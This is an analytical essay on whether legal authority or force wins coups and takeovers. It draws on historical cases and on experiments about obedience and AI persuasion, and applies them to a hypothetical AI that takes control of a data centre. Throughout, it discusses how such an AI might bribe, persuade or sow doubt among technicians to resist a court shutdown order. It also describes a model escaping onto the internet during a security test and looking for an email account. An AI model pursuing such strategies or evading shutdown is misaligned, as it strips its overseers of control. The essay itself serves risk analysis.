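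These figures fit Singh's theory without proving it. Sutton (2016), in a review titled *Seizing Power*, objects that a general may simply command more troops. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, points to coups that failed even though the plotters controlled broadcasting. In Turkey in July 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster, yet the coup collapsed within hours. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook* that the Turkish plotters made a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement, and that a general showing his own face would have been far more convincing. They also failed to shut down CNN Türk before President Erdoğan appeared on it. Singh may well be right, but his theory is difficult to test if every failed broadcast can be blamed on its wording.

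Rabinowitz also suggests that legitimacy may come before messaging, because plotters would struggle to make a convincing announcement against a government that soldiers respect. In a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana, the plotters gained control of the message but still lost because mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them.

Orbach's best counterexample is Japan, where junior officers killed several political leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo in February 1936. Senior generals were divided, and some undecided officers were starting to think that the rebels would win. Then the emperor, whose word was final in law and whom most soldiers regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the revolt down. It was over within days. Singh's theory can explain why each general obeyed once he expected the others to. But they expected this because, before anyone made an announcement, they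 shared a belief about who had the right to command.

Juan Guaidó had the opposite problem in Venezuela. Britain and the United States already recognised him as president when he posted a dawn video in April 2019 calling on the army to abandon Maduro. Some soldiers stood behind him, but Singh thought they carried little weight because of their low rank, and that a senior commander would have been more credible. Foreign recognition later gave Guaidó's appointees a claim to gold in London, but a colonel in Caracas could learn very little from it about what other colonels would do.

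### When plotters choose to move

Coup attempts fell from roughly twelve a year in the 1960s to about three by 2016, but the success rate stayed near one half. If governments had simply become harder to overthrow, one might expect a larger share of attempts to fail.

Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that the success rate of coups is weak evidence about governments, because plotters choose when to act. Suppose a plotter gains 1 if he wins and loses 1 if he fails. He comes out ahead on average only if his chance of success is above 50%. If he moves as soon as his chance gets that high, about half of such attempts will succeed, whether the government is weak or strong. A strong government makes him wait longer. If he would lose 3 by failing, he waits for a 75% chance.

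This makes it risky to use the success rate of coups to judge whether law matters. Imagine two countries in which plotters always wait for even odds. One has a supreme court whose condemnation officers take seriously, so even odds come only every twenty years. The other has no such court, and even odds come every five years. Over eighty years, the country without the court has sixteen attempts and about eight successful coups, while the country with it has four attempts and about two successes. The court has prevented three-quarters of the coups, but anyone who compared success rates would conclude that it made no difference.

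Capozza's argument also weakens the evidence about rank. A defence minister with a comfortable life may wait for 75% odds, while a captain who expects the government to arrest him next week may try at 30%. Their success rates would then differ even if they were equally good at coordinating officers. Sutton's suggestion about firepower also looks weak since, as Capozza notes, the plotters with the least firepower have the highest success rates. In his model, command and closeness to the leader matter as well as weapons, but the size of a crowd does not.

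Baker and colleagues point out that the drop in coup attempts could have other explanations, such as stronger governments, weaker incentives to rebel, or changes in how people get information and coordinate. The success rate has also varied somewhat. Powell and Thyne noted that 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded. But if the true rate were 50%, at least 12 successes would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence against Capozza.

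Capozza also qualifies the idea that coercion can replace legitimacy. In the hundred-official game, a heavier threatened penalty always made officials more willing to cooperate. In his model, fear of a purge makes waverers join early, but only up to a point, because a junta can become so frightening that nobody wants to join it.

### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, accusing the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of anti-state activity. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members of the Assembly, or at least 151, demand it.

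| Time | What happened | What soldiers, police and officials did |
|---|---|---|
| About 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declared martial law on live television | Police began closing the Assembly's gates about twenty minutes later |
| 11:00 p.m. | A military decree banning all political activity, including the Assembly's, took effect | Police let lawmakers in from about 11:06, then shut everybody out again from about 11:37 |
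| About 11:48 p.m. | Special forces landed by helicopter behind the Assembly | They came late, because an officer responsible for Seoul's airspace had repeatedly withheld clearance |
| About 12:33 a.m. | Soldiers broke windows and entered the main building | Assembly staff blocked corridors with furniture and sprayed fire extinguishers. The soldiers did not shoot |
| 1:01 a.m. | All 190 members present voted to demand an end to martial law | Soldiers started to leave within minutes |
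| About 4:27 a.m. | Yoon announced that he would lift martial law | The cabinet approved this a few minutes later |

Many of the lawmakers, including the speaker, Woo Won-shik, got in by climbing the fence. Woo then made impatient colleagues wait for the formal motion so that nobody could later call the vote invalid. He evidently believed that a procedural mistake could matter even with soldiers in the building.

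There is plenty of evidence that officials hesitated before the vote. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon telephoned him at about half past midnight, said the Assembly did not seem to have a quorum yet, and told him to break down the doors and drag people out. Yoon denied this. Kwak's soldiers dragged no one out. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that he had similar orders and told troops still on their way not to cross the bridge to the Assembly. At the Defence Counterintelligence Command, legal officers objected to a plan to seize the election commission's servers, and the teams sent to seize them never went in.

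Some of this testimony deserves less weight, because officers such as Kwak, who might go to prison for insurrection, had good reason to describe themselves as reluctant. Others had obeyed promptly, including a team from a different intelligence unit that was inside the election commission's headquarters within minutes of Yoon's speech, photographing the servers.

South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office on 4 April 2025 by a unanimous vote of eight judges. It found that the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. On this account, the hesitation of soldiers and police came before the Assembly's vote and made it possible. If the special forces had cleared the chamber at half past twelve, there would have been no vote to obey.

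The vote still seems to have changed what people did next. Martial law legally remained in force until Yoon lifted it more than three hours later, yet the soldiers left. Kwak testified that he withdrew them on his own initiative, while Yoon's side said that the president gave the order. According to prosecutors, Yoon told another commander after the vote to carry on, because he could declare martial law a second or third time. He never declared it again. By then officers across the country knew that the Assembly had voted, and knew that other officers knew it too. A colonel who stalled before the vote was disobeying orders more or less alone, but afterwards he could cite the constitution and expect his superiors and his men to do the same.

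The behaviour of the police at the gates is probably the clearest sign that law mattered in its own right. They started letting lawmakers in after commanders concluded that there was no legal basis for keeping them out. Half an hour later they closed the gates again, citing the military decree. The number of soldiers and the likely winner had not changed much in between. A claim of legal authority can evidently help a usurper as well as parliament, since the police followed the decree that night even though it was unconstitutional, as the Constitutional Court later held.

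Earlier convictions may also explain some of the hesitation. In 1996, a Seoul court convicted two former presidents, Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo, for the coup of 1979 and the killing of protesters in Gwangju the following year. A South Korean officer in 2024 had much more reason to fear a trial than a Pakistani officer in 1977, when no court had yet punished a usurper. The verdicts on Yoon's attempt add to that record. On 19 February 2026, the Seoul Central District Court found him guilty of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison.

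### When crowds withhold cooperation

The crowds in Seoul fit badly with Capozza's model, in which the number of people involved makes no difference, and with Singh's view that civilians rarely affect a coup. Longer campaigns provide better evidence about whether mass refusal works.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They included only campaigns that had at least 1,000 participants and sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its full aim within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the outcome. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53% succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

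Chenoweth and Stephan explain the gap mainly by participation. Far more people can join a strike or a march than a guerrilla army, and a large, varied crowd probably includes relatives and neighbours of the police. Soldiers and officials are then more likely to change sides or quietly stop obeying. Gene Sharp's theory of power would predict roughly this.

The comparison is observational, and people may choose peaceful methods where they already expect the police to waver, or armed revolt where peaceful protest has failed. The data also exclude campaigns that never reached 1,000 participants. The political scientist Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that they omitted dozens of larger campaigns too, and classified as nonviolent many campaigns in which protesters had rioted without weapons. Chenoweth and Stephan still found an advantage for nonviolence after controlling for factors such as regime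 type, but such controls cannot capture what organisers privately knew about their local garrison.

Nonviolent campaigns have kept their advantage over violent ones even though success rates have fallen steeply. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% of those since 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at about 8%. Chenoweth noted that recent nonviolent campaigns had peaked at about 1.3% of the population, compared with 2.7% in the 1990s, and had relied heavily on street protests, which are easier to wait out than strikes. Governments had also learned from one another how to divide and discredit protesters.

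None of these numbers isolates the effect of law. In some campaigns, the courts plainly responded to the crowd. After Slobodan Milošević lost Yugoslavia's presidential election in September 2000, the Constitutional Court annulled the result on 4 October. The next day, hundreds of thousands of people filled Belgrade, protesters stormed parliament and most of the police did little to stop them. On 6 October the same court declared the opposition candidate the winner. The crowd did have a legal claim, that officials should respect the election result, and this demand united people who disagreed about much else. But the police didn't stand aside because of a court judgment, since the only one issued by then favoured Milošević.

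### The Company and the emperor

The British conquest of Bengal is stronger evidence for the view that law follows power. The conqueror was a corporation, the East India Company, chartered in London in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1757 its troops defeated the nawab, who governed Bengal in the name of the Mughal emperor, and replaced him with a more cooperative man. At Buxar in October 1764, they beat the combined forces of a later nawab of Bengal, the ruler of neighbouring Awadh and the emperor, Shah Alam II. After that, no one in Bengal could have removed the Company by force.

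The East India Company still sought a title from the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam. In August 1765, Robert Clive, the Company's governor in Bengal, obtained the *diwani* of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, the right to collect the land revenue and administer civil justice. In return, the Company promised the emperor 2.6 million rupees a year. The historian Ghulam Hussain Khan, who lived through these events, complained that the agreement took less time than the sale of a donkey.

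The haste shows how little choice Shah Alam had, but the title was still useful to the Company. Landholders collected Bengal's revenue from the cultivators and passed it to the treasury, which relied on clerks who knew what each district owed. The Company's British staff was small, and few of them could read the accounts. As *diwan*, the Company took over an office that the landholders were used to paying, and it left an experienced Indian official, Muhammad Reza Khan, to run the collection. Clive expected about 25 million rupees a year, of which the emperor's share was roughly a tenth. That payment also bought peace with the emperor, so a tenth is an upper estimate of what Clive thought the title was worth.

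The grant was also useful outside Bengal. French and Dutch companies traded in Bengal, and Clive warned in 1767 that openly exercising English power would mean "throwing off the mask" and would provoke foreign governments. The British government's law officers had advised in 1757 that the Company could keep property granted by Indian rulers, but that the Crown had rights in territory won by conquest. The defeated emperor's grant therefore strengthened the Company's claim to the revenue against the Crown, but did not secure it. In 1767, Parliament took an interest in the new revenue, and the Company agreed to pay the state £400,000 a year.

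The Company soon stopped treating the emperor as an authority. After Shah Alam moved to Delhi in 1771 under the protection of the Company's rivals, the Marathas, Governor Warren Hastings ended the annual payments to him. The emperor could do nothing about it. In 1772 the Company took over the revenue administration directly and moved the treasury to Calcutta. It now had its own collectors and records and was setting up courts, so landholders had reason to pay it regardless of what the emperor thought. From 1773, an act of Parliament also regulated its government in Bengal. The emperor's name stayed on the Company's coins until 1835, long after it had stopped affecting who paid taxes.

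The title was most valuable for collecting revenue during the roughly seven years between the military victory and the point when the Company could run the revenue administration itself. An AI that had won a conflict but still needed existing staff to run a tax office or a power grid might likewise have good reason to seek recognition and little reason to honour its side of the bargain later.

The East India Company no longer needed the emperor's title, but it still depended on people, and most of its soldiers were Indian. When many of them mutinied in May 1857, the men from Meerut marched to Delhi and persuaded the elderly emperor, Bahadur Shah II, to let them fight in his name. He had no army and lived on a British pension, but his title was still useful to soldiers from different regions and religions who wanted a common leader. The British defeated the mutineers with troops from Britain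 and other Indian soldiers, many from Punjab, and sent Bahadur Shah into exile.

The revolt also ended the Company's rule. In 1858, Parliament transferred the Company's government of India to the Crown by statute, and the Company complied. It had ignored the emperor, whose subjects it could tax without his help, but it could not ignore Parliament, because its directors, shareholders and charter were all in Britain and much of the army that had just saved it belonged to the Crown.

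### Separating law from force

In most of these cases, a legal signal came with evidence of strength. When soldiers seized Spain's parliament in February 1981, King Juan Carlos went on television to oppose them, and Singh credits the broadcast with defeating the coup. The king was the constitutional head of state, but he was also commander-in-chief. He wore his uniform and medals on air, and he had spent hours beforehand telephoning regional commanders. In Japan, the emperor told his generals that he would lead the Imperial Guard against the rebels if they failed to act. Officers who obeyed either man may have done so because they respected his right to command or because they expected him to win.

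South Korea later came closer to separating the two. On 3 January 2025, investigators with a court warrant tried to arrest Yoon, whom the Assembly had impeached and suspended from office. About 200 guards and soldiers blocked their way, and the investigators gave up after more than five hours. On 15 January they returned with a new warrant and over a thousand police. Most of the guards stayed out of the way, and Yoon was in custody by mid-morning. The two warrants had much the same legal force, so the different outcome came mainly from the number of police and their threats to prosecute anyone who resisted. Even so, the police would hardly have sent so many officers to arrest a president without a warrant.

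In Baker and colleagues' model, a strong enough regime survives even when everybody joins the coup, and a weak enough one falls even when nobody does. The outcome depends on how many people take part only between those extremes, so that is the only range in which a vote or a judgment can change it by changing their minds. Generals, protesters and the East India Company all operated in that middle range, because they needed other people to fight, work or pay. The historical record has no example of a ruler who needed nobody, so we cannot learn from it how such a ruler would treat the law.

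## Experiments on obedience to law, authority and machines

When Japan's emperor ordered his army to put down a revolt, the order was both a legal command and a strong hint about who would win. Experimenters can separate the two because they control what participants know and what happens to anyone who disobeys. But the stakes in experiments are small, usually a few dollars or an imaginary dispute.

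### Signals that nobody enforces

Richard McAdams, who had applied the idea of a focal point to law, tested it with another legal scholar, Janice Nadler, in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (2003). They recruited 103 students, most of whom played a game for real money. Two players each chose whether to demand a resource or yield it. If one demanded and the other yielded, the first won $2 and the second nothing. If both yielded, each won $1, and if both demanded, each lost $1. The students played about nine rounds, always against a new anonymous partner.

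In some sessions, the experimenter spun a pointer in front of everyone before each round to pick which player should demand and which should yield. In others, a student "leader", who had either won a lottery or come top in a politics quiz, wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. The instructions made clear that anyone could ignore the recommendation.

| Source of the recommendation | Choices that matched it |
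|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Pointer | 65% |
| Leader picked by lottery | 74% |
| Leader picked by quiz | 76% |

The students had a reason to follow even a pointer, because it raised their average winnings. Two players who each demand at random in half the rounds win an average of 50 cents a round. If both follow the pointer, they never clash and average $1. Following it still means that one player wins nothing in that round, and many students accepted this. They also rated partners who followed the recommendation as fairer than those who didn't, by 5.3 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale. A public signal may therefore gain a little legitimacy just because everyone expects everyone else to follow it.

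In the game with a hundred officials, raising each official's chance of cooperating by 14 percentage points, from 51% to 65%, would increase the claimant's chance of winning from about 4% to about 88%.

To test the effect of law rather than a pointer, McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, asked 361 people to imagine a dispute over a stolen kitten that a stranger, Morgan, had bought in good faith. The participant and Morgan each had to insist on keeping the cat or give in, without knowing what the other would do. Some participants read that an old court case made Morgan the owner, and others read that no court had settled the point. All read that the police and courts would do nothing either way.

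McAdams and Nadler also varied what would happen if both people insisted. In one version, the cat would go to a distant shelter that might destroy it, so anyone who expected Morgan to insist did better by giving in. In the other, the cat would go to a responsible owner far away, so insisting was the better choice whatever Morgan did.

| If both insist | Insisted with no legal rule | Insisted when the law favoured Morgan |
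|---|---|---|
| The cat may die | 44% | 27% |
| The cat gets a distant but good home | 66% | 64% |

The unenforced rule made a difference only where people needed to avoid a clash, as the focal point theory predicts. This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because a direct test of whether the rule had a larger effect in the first version was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). The rule also had almost no effect on the 97 people who said they had chosen what they deserved. In a second experiment, with 92 law students, a default rule of contract law also helped imaginary negotiators settle on the same terms, even though they were free to replace it.

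In the data-centre example, these results suggest that a court order would influence a technician who is willing to shut down the servers but afraid of being the only one to try. It would probably have much less effect on a technician who will take the AI's double pay whatever her colleagues do.

### What a new law tells people about each other

On the evening of 23 March 2020, Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, unexpectedly ordered people to stay at home because of the coronavirus. *How laws affect the perception of norms* (Galbiati, Henry and colleagues, 2021) used a large international survey that was already under way to compare Britain with other countries over the same few days. The survey asked people whether they supported various measures and whether they thought their compatriots did.

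After the order was announced, the share of Britons who thought that others supported a stay-at-home rule rose by about 14 percentage points relative to the other countries. The rise was 13 points for closing shops, 7 for avoiding gatherings and 3 for not shaking hands. Britons' own opinions hardly changed. Before the order, they had underestimated how many other Britons already agreed with them, and the order partly corrected this.

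Enforcement was light. Police issued fewer than 16,000 fines in three months, compared with over a million in France, and the fine was £60. Yet time spent in parks fell by 29 percentage points. Galbiati and colleagues could not show that the change in beliefs caused the change in behaviour, because the mobility data came from a separate source. The announcement may also have convinced people that the virus was more dangerous than they had thought. When the researchers pooled all the countries that locked down during those days, the effects were at most about half as large.

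A court judgment can have a similar effect. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015. After the ruling, people thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes stayed much the same. The theory of law as coordination depends on this kind of change in people's beliefs about one another.

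Galbiati and colleagues suggest that the lockdown order was informative because an elected government has to worry about voters, so people infer from its orders what the public will put up with. A decree from an AI that did not need anyone's approval would give them no such information.

Rules can also make people stop looking for reasons. In *Norms as obligations*, Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025) ran an online game in which one person divided money with another and could look up missing facts about the payoffs. Without a rule, participants looked for the facts they thought important. When the experimenters gave them a rule, they followed it without looking. This habit would help a judge if it stopped technicians from weighing the AI's offer. But participants followed the rule whatever it required, so the habit might also help an AI that could issue its own rules.

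### How an authority got its position

The first McAdams and Nadler game provides a small test of whether it matters how a leader was chosen. The leader had won either a quiz or a lottery and could not punish anyone. Students followed the quiz winner 76% of the time and the lottery winner 74%, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

Elections seem to matter more. In *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, Grossman and Baldassarri (2012) had more than 1,500 farmers in Uganda play a game where they could contribute money to a common fund and one person had the power to punish. Groups that elected this person contributed more than groups where a lottery made the choice. This is evidence that consent to an authority makes people more cooperative, though the vote may also have shown farmers that their neighbours wanted the system to work. A lottery is also unlike a coup, because nobody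 has much reason to resent the winner.

Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2015), in *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority*, measured legitimacy by what people did. "Citizens" contributed to a common fund, and an "authority" could then punish one of them. The others chose whether to help the authority, hinder it or stay out of it. When citizens could see the authority's actions clearly, they helped an authority on a fixed salary more than one that kept the fines, even after the analysis accounted for their own financial interests. The salaried authority lost support when its decisions were harder to observe.

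This design has an advantage over a questionnaire because hindering the authority is a small version of what engineers and clerks would do if they refused an order. But Dickson and colleagues varied the authority's pay and openness, not how it came to office. The citizens may also have disliked greed without any view about who had the right to be obeyed. If the result does carry over to larger institutions, it is a problem for the view that an AI would need legal title, because an AI administrator that took nothing for itself and published its reasons might do fairly well by these standards without it.

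The best-known survey evidence comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone, and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they had broken everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. People who thought that the police and courts had a right to be obeyed reported fewer offences, even after he accounted for how likely they thought they were to be caught. Their belief in that right depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted.

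Tyler's respondents reported their own offences, and they may have exaggerated both their respect for the law and their good behaviour. A cautious or conscientious temperament could also lead people both to respect the law and to obey it. In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the later research and concluded that it had not shown that fairer treatment by the police causes people to obey the law more.

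Later studies have struggled to avoid this problem. *On the dual motivational force of legitimate authority* used data from a randomised trial of fairer policing and found that people complied more if they felt a duty to obey and thought the institution was just. However, the trial randomised how the police behaved, since researchers cannot randomly assign a sense of duty. In *Enhancing Tax Compliance through Coercive and Legitimate Power of Tax Authorities*, participants said they would pay more of their tax when the experimenters described the tax authority as legitimate, but they did not have to pay anything when they said so.

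An authority can also lose legitimacy. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* reports experiments in which people read about an authority punishing someone for an act. Those who saw little wrong with the act considered the authority less legitimate and were less willing to obey the law. A court that jailed engineers for working for a popular AI could therefore make other engineers less willing to obey the law.

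Courts have decades of familiar ritual that a new authority lacks. In *Losing, but Accepting*, Gibson, Lodge and Woodson showed some members of a nationally representative American sample the robe, the gavel and the court building. Among people who knew little about the Supreme Court, seeing these symbols strengthened the link between supporting the court and accepting a ruling they disliked. A usurper who keeps the judges and their symbols in place might benefit from the same effect.

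### Taking orders from a machine

In 2013, Derek Cormier and colleagues at the University of Manitoba asked 27 people to rename computer files by hand for 80 minutes, a task nearly everyone wants to quit. Whenever participants tried to stop, a supervisor urged them to continue. Under a human supervisor, 86% continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% under a small humanoid robot. In a similar experiment reported by Konrad Maj and colleagues in Poland in 2025, 75% obeyed the human and 63% obeyed the robot. People under the robot also worked more slowly, renaming 224 files on average, compared with 355 under the human.

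People can obey without working hard. This would matter to an AI that needed skilled repairs, because a technician who deliberately works slowly may cause nearly as much trouble as one who quits.

Results conflict when the order is to harm someone. Tomasz Grzyb, Konrad Maj and Dariusz Doliński found in 2023 that 90% of participants pressed every button on what they believed was an electric shock generator, whether a professor or a robot gave the instructions. But Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, in four experiments with a far larger sample of 1,701 people, consistently found that employees were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one.

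In an apparent emergency, people may follow a robot without considering its authority. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech filled a corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 participants followed a guide robot, although half had watched it make navigation errors a few minutes earlier.

In all these experiments, people had put the robot in charge, so participants who obeyed it may really have been obeying the university. An AI that had stopped taking orders from its owner would lose that institutional backing as soon as staff found out. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people would respond to an AI whose takeover nobody has noticed than to one that a judge has publicly ordered disconnected.

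### Persuasion in place of command

An AI might not have to give orders if it could talk people into helping. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments comprising 18,978 conversations. In most of them, British participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated it again. The table gives the average shift compared with people who chatted about something non-political.

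| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could each win up to £1,000. The AI still beat them, and further coaching, in which they practised against it, brought no clear improvement. The AI normally answered within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage disappeared only when the experimenters made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did.

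The advantage seems to come mainly from how many factual claims the AI can fit into a conversation, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, also found that AI models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. A later correction reversed the effect. So an AI might convince a technician that a court order was forged, but the court could probably persuade her otherwise if it could reach her.

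The AI also affected how much money people gave away. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to a children's charity. A conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

These effects faded. In an earlier large study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the change remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, an average shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after four and a half months. This fading would not matter to an AI that needed a technician to ignore a court order for one afternoon, but an AI that needed a workforce for years would have to keep persuading it.

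An AI would also have to get people to listen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation shifted it by 21.

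Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs that AI was changing minds on a large scale outside such studies and found none. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects AI's persuasive ability to be hard to turn into real influence.

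That is reassuring about elections, but less so about a workplace. An AI that runs a payroll can require its staff to attend a meeting, and it has their attention all day. It would be more like the experimenter who pays people to sit through the conversation than a chatbot that discusses tax policy only when somebody brings it up.

People also would not necessarily be on their guard, even if they knew they were dealing with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise, with an AI. Those who knew it was an AI saw little point in trying to change its mind, offered fewer objections and moved further towards its position than those who believed it was human. Labels on written messages do not seem to help either. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026)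 reports that in a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans, telling readers that an AI had written a policy message made it no less persuasive.

A machine can persuade people who still object to its role. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) describe a penalty for campaigns that use an AI to contact people, and point out that most persuasion studies never measure whether people find such contact legitimate. A technician might accept an AI's argument for keeping the servers on while thinking the AI has no right to run the company.

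### Consent without recognition

Salib and Goldstein expect law to matter while an AI needs people. The persuasion results suggest that an AI might instead get people's help by persuading them, without needing legal recognition. In the Hackenburg experiments, 48% of the participants who began by opposing a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. An AI that converted 48 of 100 hostile officials would still be 12 short of the 60 it needed in the earlier game, but a bribe or a threat could make up the difference.

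But the persuasion experiments measured what participants thought about a policy, not what they expected other people to do. Separate conversations, like the sealed letters in that game, could convince every official and still leave them all unwilling to act, because none would know that the others agreed. The AI would have to make their agreement visible, perhaps by publishing a list of everyone who had promised to stay at work, but people might suspect that it had made up the names. A judgment in open court is harder to fake and doesn't depend on trusting the AI.

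Stopping people from acting together is easier. According to *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI made participants less confident in their political beliefs, but an AI that tried to make them more confident had no detectable effect. This suggests that an AI can create doubt more easily than confidence. An AI trying to rule a country would need officials to feel sure it would succeed, but the AI in the data-centre example only needs the bank clerk, the guard and the technician to doubt the court order.

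Bribing technicians does not avoid the law as completely as persuading them might. If an AI bribes them from the company's account, the bank's staff must still treat its instructions as valid, so legal recognition matters at the bank even if it no longer matters to the technicians. The AI could avoid this dependence only if it could pay with something that no bank or court controlled, such as cryptocurrency it held itself or services it provided directly, and if the technicians would accept that.

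### Orders under threat

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are still the closest laboratory research has come to the situation of a person under pressure to do something wrong. An experimenter told participants to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In the standard version, 26 of 40 men continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Milgram had asked psychiatrists to predict the result, and they expected about one person in a thousand to go that far. Their error is a good reason to distrust any study that asks people what they would do, including the cat dispute and the tax experiment.

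Milgram's variations on his experiment are more useful here than his best-known result. When the experimenter gave instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of participants obeyed to the end. People may also be less likely to obey an AI that gives its orders through a screen. When two of Milgram's assistants, posing as participants, refused to continue, only 4 of 40 people went on to the maximum shock. Seeing a few others refuse can evidently stop people from obeying, which is what a court order is supposed to do.

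Blunt commands worked badly. In the psychologist Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication of Milgram's obedience experiment, the experimenter's last scripted prompt was that the participant had no choice but to go on. Nobody who heard it continued. Some psychologists infer that Milgram's participants had been trying to help with what they took to be worthwhile science. If so, the experiment was a study of legitimacy as much as of obedience.

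But Milgram's participants could leave at any time and keep their money. Nobody threatened their jobs or families, and no ethics committee would now allow an experimenter to make such threats convincingly. Higher stakes could change the results in either direction, because the AI might fire a technician for obeying the court, and the court might imprison the technician for disobeying.

In the game with a hundred officials, a court ruling that raised their estimate of the claimant's chances from 60% to 80% was enough to make them cooperate. If they stood to lose thirty times as much by backing a loser as they would gain by backing a winner, instead of three times as much, they would need to be about 97% sure the claimant would win, and the same ruling would not be enough. The experiments on focal points measure how much a signal influences people who stand to lose a dollar, and we can't infer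 from them how much it would influence people who stand to lose their liberty. The officers who stalled in Seoul did take that risk, but they were disobeying a human president, not an AI.

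## What current AI systems need from people and how they treat rules

A technician's refusal can stop an AI only if the AI needs the technician. As of December 2026, the most capable systems still need people for nearly all physical work. They also need a person or company with legal standing to open accounts and sign contracts. Legal recognition could let them do this themselves, but they would still need people for physical work.

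Some of an AI's reliance on people is legal, and would end if every court and official recognised the AI as a person and an owner. It could then open its own bank account, for example, instead of relying on somebody else's. It would still need a crew to mend the substation after a storm, because that reliance is physical.

### What keeps a system running

| What an AI needs | Kind of dependence | Who could withdraw it | How soon the AI would suffer |
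|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Physical to make, legal to buy | Chip makers and their suppliers, or a government that forbids the sale | Perhaps not for years, if it only has to keep its existing machines running |
| Electricity | Physical | The utility, power-station crews and fuel suppliers | Within days, once the batteries and diesel run out |
| Repairs | Physical | Technicians and parts suppliers | Between minutes and years, depending on the part |
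| Accounts for money, computing and communication | Legal | Banks, cloud providers and telephone companies | At once |
| An operator that runs it | Both | The operator's directors and engineers, or a government that gives them orders | At once, if the operator holds every copy |

Of the things AI systems now need from people, chips would be the hardest for an AI to produce alone. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and both companies rely on many specialised suppliers. If those firms stopped work, an AI could not expand, but the chips it already had would keep working.

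Repairs are less urgent than one might expect. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a training run on 16,384 chips broke off unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, mostly because of hardware. Software restarted the run almost every time, and staff had to intervene substantially only three times, though somebody still had to replace the broken parts eventually. Even if every failure had destroyed a chip and nobody had replaced any, half the chips would still have been working after about four years at the same failure rate per chip. A failed cooling system is much more serious, because it can stop a whole hall within minutes. Technicians might therefore take a long time to stop an AI by staying at home, but they could do it in an afternoon by coming in and pulling the cables.

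The law requires banks to know who their customers are. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes these rules as tying transactions to identifiable persons to detect fraud and money laundering. An AI therefore has to use a bank account that a person or company has opened, or go without one.

One provider's requirements do little to stop an AI system if another provider doesn't impose them, as a recent incident shows. Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, got onto the internet by mistake during a security test. It tried to register an email address, but it needed a telephone number and could not find a way to pay for one. According to Anthropic, it then found a free email service it could use instead.

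### An order that switched off two models

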